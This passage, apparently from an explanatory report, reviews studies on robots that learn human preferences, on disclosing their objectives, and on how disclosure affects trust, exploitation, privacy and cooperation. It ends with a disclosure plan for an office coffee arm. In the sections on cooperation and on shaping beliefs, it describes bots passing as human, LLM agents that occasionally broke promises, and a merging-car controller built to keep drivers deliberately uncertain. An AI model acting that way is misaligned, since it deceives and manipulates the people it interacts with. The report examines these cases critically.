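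Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment may not always be best, and that robots might look for a middle ground. Their argument depends on people judging advice by its outcome, without allowing for what the robot could have known. Some people do, but a cautious person may not resent armour they turned out not to need. If they do resent it, the robot could first try telling them how likely a threat had been, before recommending risks they don't want to take.

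In this model, shared values affect trust only by making more recommendations succeed. The simulated people never learn the robot's weights, so the simulation can't show how explaining them would affect trust.

### Adapting to real people

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested the same idea on 54 students. The search took place in a video game, and the "robot" making recommendations was software. Each mission had 40 buildings. Encountering a threat unprotected reduced health by 5 points, and the armoured robot took about 15 seconds to arrive. Participants rated their trust on a slider after every building.

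Each person played three missions with three kinds of robot, without knowing which was which. The first kept fixed weights and assumed the person shared them. The second learned the person's weights from their choices and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third, an adaptive robot, learned the person's weights and adopted them as its own.

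For 30 participants, the robot began with an estimate based on earlier players from the same population. For the other 24, it began by treating every weighting of health against time as equally likely. The table leaves out the robot that learned but did not adapt.

| Measure | Poor start, fixed | Poor start, adaptive | Good start, fixed | Good start, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
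| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 55.8 |

After a poor start, adapting significantly improved every measure except performance. Learning without adapting did not help. Average trust in that robot was 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for the robot with fixed weights. After a good start, adapting made no significant difference, except that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive robot less predictable. With this many measures, the difference could also be due to chance.

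The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports the same 24-person experiment, so it does not independently confirm the results. The real missions had only one level of danger, with threats in 23 of the 40 buildings, so the finding that misalignment matters mainly at high risk still depends on the simulation.

The rise in recommendations followed, from 28 to 36, reflects how well the adaptive robot predicted people's choices more than how much they relied on it. The 2024 chapter points out that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made similar choices whichever robot they had. The adaptive robot had learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway, which would explain why people trusted it more and found the task easier without performing measurably better.

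Participants never saw the robot's weights, so people evidently don't need an explanation to come to trust a robot that shares their priorities, provided they see enough of its recommendations. An explanation might help them trust such a robot sooner, or recognize earlier that a robot doesn't share their priorities, but neither experiment tested this.

### What disclosure does on average

Most research on disclosure concerns automation transparency: showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, selected from 1,575 papers. Overall, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency seemed to improve their performance and their awareness of the situation without adding to their workload.

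The review is limited as evidence about robots and trust. About half of its experiments were military, and only one was in robotics. It recorded whether each outcome improved or worsened but did not combine effect sizes, and it did not cover trust as an outcome.

Meta-analyses have not settled the matter. Rajabiyazdi combined effect sizes from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, though ten varied studies may be too few to reveal a modest effect. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, cites evidence that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload. Its sources are *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), work by van de Merwe and colleagues, and another review.

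A robot's communication could reduce or increase people's workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* explains that a robot that reports the cause of a problem saves people from guessing, but that long descriptions and complicated animations take effort to follow.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) is useful because it measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. A recommender suggested one of them and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, it also showed how it made its calculations and the predicted outcome of each plan. The added information made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust.

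Some participants also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Seeing this had no overall effect on accuracy. When the recommender's confidence was low, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. In the terms of the earlier example, their bias changed but their sensitivity did not improve.

The same paper describes earlier experiments that found over-reliance. In two of them, transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong overall, but it also made them more likely to agree with the advice, and most of the benefit came from accepting right advice more often. In a third, people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from right advice, as the owner did in the invented case. The paper suggests that people may not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

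Few of these displays disclose anything like a reward function. Eight of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review followed a model with three levels of transparency: the system's goals and current state, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts. One design that van de Merwe and colleagues describe came close to disclosing a reward function by showing a robotic squad member's priorities. It also showed the robot's resources, forecasts and uncertainty, so a benefit could have come from any of the four.

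In the vehicle experiment, people could always see how much time, fuel and the risk of discovery counted in each mission, so the benefit came from adding calculations and forecasts to those weights. That result is encouraging for plans to display the coffee arm's predicted routes alongside its exchange rates, but it doesn't establish what effect the exchange rates would have by themselves. Sanneman and colleagues did disclose reward functions, but their experiments mainly measured understanding and workload.

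### Showing people what a real robot is aiming for

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied disclosure on a real robot arm. Their 25 participants steered the arm with a joystick while it guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm's movement was a blend,

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot,

in which the robot's share α grew as it became more confident of its guess.

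The researchers compared no feedback with four ways of revealing the robot's guess. The robot either drew a box on a screen around the most likely object or named it aloud. In some versions, it also gave its confidence in the alternatives. Participants used each version to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's guess was right and reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly, so showing the robot's best guess was enough for coordination.

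The effect on trust was less clear. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the single box on the screen raised trust significantly, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, the same box raised average trust by almost as much, from 4.40 to 5.28. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task as well as the design, but the results are compatible with a similar benefit in both tasks that this small study detected in only one.

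Participants' preferences depended on the task. About half (52%) preferred the screen with all the confidence scores when shelving groceries, but only 16% did when sorting recycling. For recycling, 48% preferred the single box. One participant said they hadn't looked at the labels or numbers during the sorting.

Here too, the effect of knowing the robot's guess is mixed with the effect of the robot's success. People who could see the guess steered better, so the robot helped them better, and that help may have raised their trust. Like legible motion, the feedback revealed only the robot's immediate goal, not its trade-offs.

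### What people infer from success rates

A developer who can't describe a robot's objective can still report how often the robot succeeds. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people interpret these success rates. The study recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from the sink to the stove, and then watched a video of a real robot succeeding or failing.

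Before each video, participants saw up to four kinds of information: an estimated success rate for the task, a likely way for the robot to fail, and the same two facts about a similar task. The estimates were actual results that the researchers presented as the robot's own predictions.

Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot and more willing to trust it, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in their answers. Descriptions of failures had neither effect, although most participants called them useful. The researchers had expected any additional information to make people more comfortable, but someone who reads that the robot may drop a vase should probably become less comfortable and stand closer to the robot.

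The figures also may not have helped people much in predicting outcomes. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have done at least as well. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Still, showing people a success rate can change how they feel about a robot without making them much better at predicting when it will fail.

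Sheidlower and colleagues also questioned 14 people who were watching a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. These participants also found all four kinds of information useful. Several had concerns that the online participants had not raised, such as how much space the robot takes up, and one worried about a can landing on their ceramic tile floor. Being in the room may draw attention to problems that a success rate doesn't measure. For example, if the coffee arm succeeds on 95% of trips, its owner would still want to know whether the other 5% end with a cold drink or with coffee spilled on a laptop.

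### Trust that follows manner or mistakes

Other recent studies with physical robots did not disclose the robot's reward to people, but they show how much trust scores can change for other reasons. In Heron and Lau's pilot study, 29 people solved puzzles with a small robot that conversed without a hidden operator. One version of the robot answered questions and gave basic guidance. The other also offered encouragement, responded to signs of frustration and suggested ways to reason through the problem.

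Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on the questionnaire about how the interaction felt, compared with 39 for the plain one. On the questionnaire about reliability, it scored 77 compared with 59. Task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the plain one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.47). The higher trust had some basis, because the responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often. But when Heron and Lau included the five failed conversations, the advantage roughly halved and its margin of error included zero.

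Naderi and colleagues tracked people's trust in a real four-legged robot as it succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty people worked with the robot, which fetched foam bricks for a wall or reported how many were left in storage. It showed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance.

| Moment | Trust when fetching (0–100) | Trust when reporting (0–100) |
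|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The apology recovered 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second. Only the apology came between the last two measurements, so people had no new evidence that the robot could do the job. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, which suggests that people judged the two partly separately. Every participant received the apology, so Naderi and colleagues can't tell how much trust would have returned without it.

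An experiment described by Drexel University tested whether a more expressive robot loses more trust when it makes mistakes. Fifty men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact with half of them, and said the same things to the other half without moving. After two good interactions, the robot began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons for its advice.

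*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that expressive design can make a robot's errors disproportionately damaging to trust. The experiment's simpler measures only partly support this. Reported trust fell sharply for both the expressive and non-expressive versions, and the robot's influence over people's decisions fell by more than half. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write in their own account of the experiment, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive.

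People whose levels of the hormone oxytocin were higher during the errors trusted the expressive robot less, and those who trusted it less also tended to be less influenced by it. The researchers did not find this chain of associations with the motionless robot. These analyses were exploratory, with about 25 men in each group. The errors also always came last in the main experiment, after a long session, though Topoglu and colleagues report small effects in the same direction when they varied the order.

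The simpler result, that people stopped following a robot whose advice had become bad, held for both versions. They could tell the advice was bad because the robot interrupted them and talked nonsense. A coffee arm with the wrong c gives no such signs, because it moves just as smoothly along a route its owner would reject. The owner may keep trusting it until the coffee falls.

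## Deciding how much to disclose, and to whom

An owner who knows nothing about the arm's objective has to guess where it is safe to leave the laptop. Most people would probably assume that a machine sold for carrying coffee around an office is careful with laptops. With c = 0.2, that assumption would be wrong once the printer arrived.

Disclosing nothing also makes it hard to assign responsibility. If the arm spills coffee on the laptop, the manufacturer may have set the penalty too low, the owner may have taught the arm carelessly, or the camera may have missed the laptop. Without a record of c and where it came from, the owner and the manufacturer can each blame the other.

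But telling everyone everything has costs too, and some of them fall on the owner.

### What people assume about an unexplained robot

The best-known evidence that people guess wrongly about robots comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. A hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and drove it in circles, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot when it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

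Computerworld reports that in smaller follow-up tests, five people trusted the robot after seeing it break down. When the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two followed its directions and two stayed beside it instead of leaving by an exit.

Georgia Tech's researchers suspect that participants saw the robot as an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. Neither idea implies that an explanation would have helped, and the experiment didn't test this, because no group received one. Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly a mistake, since it pointed to a real exit. Following it toward the dark room is harder to justify, but very few people faced that choice.

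Later results are more mixed. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which robots either led people to an exit or stood still and pointed the way. The table gives the share of people who followed.

| What people had seen | Robot led the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
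| Earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

These people did take the robot's mistakes into account, but the crowd influenced them more. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) found that 12 of 14 people in a physical experiment followed a robot that had guided them correctly beforehand. Smoke and a real corridor may make people more compliant than a screen does, but Wagner says that physical tests of the simulation results have had mixed success. So people do over-trust robots in emergencies, but they don't generally over-trust robots that haven't been explained to them.

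Robinette and colleagues concluded, in a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Wagner advises that evacuation robots act with authority and avoid lengthy explanations. Building managers can follow both recommendations by explaining the robot during fire drills and using only a fault light to signal malfunctions during a real fire.

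### Rules that people can exploit

A colleague who learns that the arm will go up to 50 cm out of its way to avoid a laptop could leave an old one on their side of the desk to keep the arm away. The more reliably a robot gives way, the more useful this knowledge becomes. The problem is much more serious for a car that always stops for pedestrians, because it may hardly move if people learn that they can step in front of it whenever they like.

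In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this behaviour in recordings of real traffic around Waymo's automated cars. Drivers who changed lanes left a median gap of 7.58 m in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of other cars. The difference remained when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%).

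The drivers may have been exploiting the car's caution or correctly judging that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues think the drivers' higher relative speed supports exploitation. But the median driver entered the lane about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, which would widen the gap after the lane change and make a short gap less risky. Nobody had told these drivers the car's rule, so keeping it secret would not have prevented either behavior.

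*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 27 people each crossed in front of a slow automated vehicle 20 times, after being told that a human passenger would abort the crossing if it became dangerous. The passenger made only three emergency stops in 540 crossings, but all three were for people who exploited this safeguard because they knew about it. They were deliberately testing it, and said they would have been less aggressive without it.

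Soni and Fox's remedy is for the vehicle to yield usually but not always. Suppose a pedestrian loses 2 seconds by waiting, and a conflict in which neither side gives way costs them the equivalent of U seconds. If the vehicle keeps going with probability q, waiting is the better choice when

q · U > 2.

With U = 100, the value the vehicle's controller assumed, q needs to be only slightly above 2%. With U = 3, the value that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour, it would have to exceed 67%. (This treats the crossing as a single decision, whereas the vehicle's actual model has a sequence of them.)

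The developers could publish such a strategy without weakening it, because a pedestrian who knows the odds still can't tell what the vehicle will do this time. One objection is that no one should threaten pedestrians with a collision. Soni and Fox suggest that the discomfort of a near approach might be a sufficient threat, which would be consistent with the low value of U.

A car can also signal what it is doing now without implying that it will do the same next time. According to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), people were more willing to cross when a vehicle communicated that it intended to yield. The message is meant to have this effect, which becomes a problem only if people assume the vehicle will always yield.

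### What a robot reveals about its teacher

A robot that has learned one person's preferences may reveal them to others. Suppose the owner dislikes one colleague and has taught a robot arm to keep well away from that colleague's chair. Anyone who watches a few deliveries, including the colleague, could infer the dislike from the arm's movements, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior.

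Adding noise to a robot's policy may not stop others from inferring its reward. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) trained agents in 24 small grid worlds using differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness to hide the influence of private data. They then tried to reconstruct the reward as an attacker who knew the grid and the policy. The reconstruction error did not depend on the strength of the privacy setting, so adding more noise gave the reward no measurable extra protection. This could be because the attack worked equally badly at every setting, since many rewards fit the same policy.

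Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, point out that people may consent to a robot recording them without realising what it can infer from the recordings. Bystanders can then infer sensitive information from the robot's personalised behaviour. The paper also recommends deleting or securely retiring learned models when the robot's work ends. Otherwise, a robot arm passed on to a new office with its old weights would carry over its former owner's preferences.

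A robot can deliver private information discreetly. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) tested this with a robot tutor that criticised 40 people's Japanese while a stranger sat nearby. For half of them, the robot spoke the criticism aloud. For the others, it looked for the stranger, turned away and showed the same words on its display instead. People rated the discreet robot as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, but the evidence that it reduced embarrassment was inconclusive. Preferences that determine where a robot's arm moves are harder to hide than words on a screen, because people nearby can see the movement.

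The owner's privacy also has limits. A colleague whose laptop is on the desk has a good claim to know how the arm treats it, even if the owner chose the penalty. But neither hiding nor disclosing the dislike of the colleague's chair is attractive, so it would be better to give the arm the same penalty for everyone's chair.

### The cost to cooperation

Disclosure can make people less cooperative even when they learn nothing they could exploit. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted not to. Half played against a person and half against a bot. In each group, the researchers told some people truthfully which they were playing against and told the others the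 opposite.

Bots that passed as human were better than people at sustaining cooperation. When people knew they were playing a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. This bias did not fade as people gained experience with the bot. The researchers told 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

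The bots disclosed that they were machines, but not what they were trying to achieve. People can already see that a coffee arm is a machine, so it cannot hide that fact. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that researchers would need to test other disclosures, such as a description of the bot's tendency to help others.

The loss can be avoided. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with 1,152 participants, who exchanged messages with their partners before each decision. They openly labelled the language-model partners and gave them different personalities. "Fair" agents, which balanced their own interests against the shared ones, got about as much cooperation as humans did (p = 0.3 for the difference). Selfish agents and agents that always tried to help both got significantly less.

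This result is encouraging for disclosure but awkward for designers, because the fair agents occasionally broke their promises and the helpful ones did not. Participants knew that their partners were machines but not which personality they had, so an agent that announced it would put itself slightly first might do worse.

Other evidence also suggests that the penalty varies. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* found that labelling the bots in a sharing game had no significant effect on wealth or satisfaction, although this check had only 128 participants. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people's readiness to exploit cooperative machines differs between cultures.

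Even where disclosure has drawbacks, people may be owed the truth. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with machines must make the choice themselves, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect because a jury knows the screen is there. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt favours a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

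Consent is easier to seek for disclosing a robot's objective than its identity, because asking people whether they want to know the objective doesn't reveal it. For example, the robot arm's owner can ask a colleague whether they want to know how the arm treats their laptop. Developers therefore can't use the difficulty about consent as an excuse for withholding a robot's trade-offs from people who want to know them.

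### Choosing what people will believe

A company can mislead people without hiding anything or saying anything false. If it tries ten accurate explanations and keeps the one that persuades the most people to accept the arm's proposals, that explanation may well make them worse at spotting bad proposals. Andriella and colleagues warn that people examine a robot least closely when it has a trusted role, such as tutor or carer, which is also when it influences them most. They recommend restricting emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless users or other key stakeholders explicitly allow them.

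A robot can also plan its movements to influence beliefs. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built such a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The car estimates φ, how strongly the driver believes that it will give way, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will yield). It then adds a cost for beliefs it doesn't want:

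C = β · C_influence + (1 − β) · C_trust.

With β = 1, the car tries to keep the driver uncertain, with a slight preference for seeming assertive. With β = 0, it tries to be predictable, with a slight preference for seeming accommodating. If H(φ) is the driver's uncertainty in bits, the costs are

C_influence = 0.8 · (1 − H(φ))² + 0.2 · φ²

C_trust = 0.9 · H(φ)² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)².

| Driver's belief that the car will yield | Influence cost | Trust cost |
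|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence version therefore favours leaving the driver completely uncertain about what it will do. A mixed version normally favours trust, but switches to influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7.

Thirty people drove against each version 20 times in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about each version.

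| Median rating | Trust | Mixed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Drivers took advantage of the trust version, and blocked it more as the session went on. The mixed version deterred them significantly better, and about as well as the influence version (p = 0.81). Mun and colleagues emphasise that it also kept significantly more trust than the influence version. But its median trust rating was 3, below the middle of the scale, so most of these drivers did not trust it. They also found it harder to predict than the trust version (4 against 6).

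It is unclear whether the car needs to be unpredictable. In simulation, an openly assertive version did no better than the trust version. But the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, so the result partly follows from that assumption. They did not test an openly assertive car with real drivers. A car that signals clearly and then merges might succeed without losing as much trust.

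Designers can check any attempt to shape people's beliefs by asking whether it would still work if people knew about it. The merging car's tactic might, because a driver who knows that the car is sometimes deliberately unpredictable still can't predict its next merge, but nobody has tested this. A showroom demonstration with only short detours would stop working, because it depends on buyers not noticing that the long ones are missing.

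### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article does not require providers to tell people what the system optimises.

Article 13 goes further for high-risk systems, which must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations. The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 13 does not yet apply to AI that is high-risk because it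 is a safety component of a machine. Anyone building a robot for one of the listed uses should check the current consolidated text.

The Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of an objective in Annex IV, under which the technical documentation for a high-risk system must state what the system is "designed to optimise for" and how much its parameters matter. Providers prepare this documentation for regulators, not the public, and an office coffee arm probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The wording also leaves a gap, because a manufacturer could correctly report that it designed the arm to protect laptops even if the arm had learned a penalty of only 0.2.

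The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Where relevant, it requires manufacturers to make machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy communicate their planned actions to operators, such as what they will do and why. "I am going around the laptop" would arguably meet this requirement without mentioning 50 cm.

IEEE 7001, published in 2021, is a voluntary standard that grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each group of people. For users, level 3 means the robot must briefly explain what it has just done if asked. At level 4, users can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to their needs. A robot arm could meet level 4 by showing the routes it would take over hypothetical desks, without stating its reward function.

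None of these rules gives the people around a robot a general right to know its objective.

### A decision for the coffee arm

Suppose the owner has taught the arm to detour up to 50 cm for a laptop, 40 cm for a phone and 20 cm for the owner's notebook. The manufacturer and the owner could agree on the following.

| Audience | What they are told | When | What is withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
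| Owner, who teaches the arm | All the exchange rates, the longest detour it accepts, the shortest it refuses, and any features it is unsure about | After teaching, after every change, and on request | Raw network weights, because the owner can't use them |
| Co-worker at the desk | The next route, and the 50 and 40 cm limits, which also cover their own laptop and phone | The route before each trip; the limits on the first day and after any change | The limit for the owner's notebook, because it is private and doesn't affect them |
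| Bystander | Where the cup is going and how to stop the arm | When they come within reach | All trade-offs, because they have only seconds and the preferences aren't theirs |
| Auditor | The full reward function with units, how the arm learned it, test results, known failures and a log of changes | Before installation, after major updates and after any accident | People's names, unless an investigation needs them |

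The co-worker's row is the hardest to decide. Someone who knows the 50 cm limit can use an old laptop as a decoy to keep the arm away. But if this adds 50 cm to each of 20 trips a day and the arm moves at 20 cm per second, the delay is only 50 seconds a day. Letting the co-worker predict when the cup will pass their own laptop is worth that delay, and the owner can ask them to remove the decoy. For a car in traffic, exploitation would do much more harm and could injure someone, so its developers have a better reason to change the rule itself.

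Withholding the notebook's limit only partly protects the owner, because a patient co-worker could estimate it from the arm's routes. The arm should warn the owner of this during teaching and ask which preferences it may act on in front of others. Nilgar and colleagues cite earlier work on robot coaching in which people found disclosure more appropriate when the robot first asked for the user's approval.

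Timing needs a limit as well, since a co-worker who hears an announcement for every movement will soon stop listening. Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, formalise this for a patrolling robot that reports hazards. It tries to minimise

expected harm + λ · alarm fatigue,

where λ sets how much needless alerts count. It tells only people nearby about minor risks, and adds remote responders and a coordination system as the danger grows. The coffee arm could similarly display its route silently and speak only when the cup is about to enter someone's reach. It would have to generate that warning locally, because the patrolling robot took about 12 seconds per message, mostly waiting for models in the cloud.

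A fault overrides these distinctions. If the camera fails, the arm should stop and show everyone a warning light, whatever they knew beforehand. If coffee still reaches a laptop, the auditor's log should record whether the arm had detected the laptop, what penalty it applied and who last changed that penalty.
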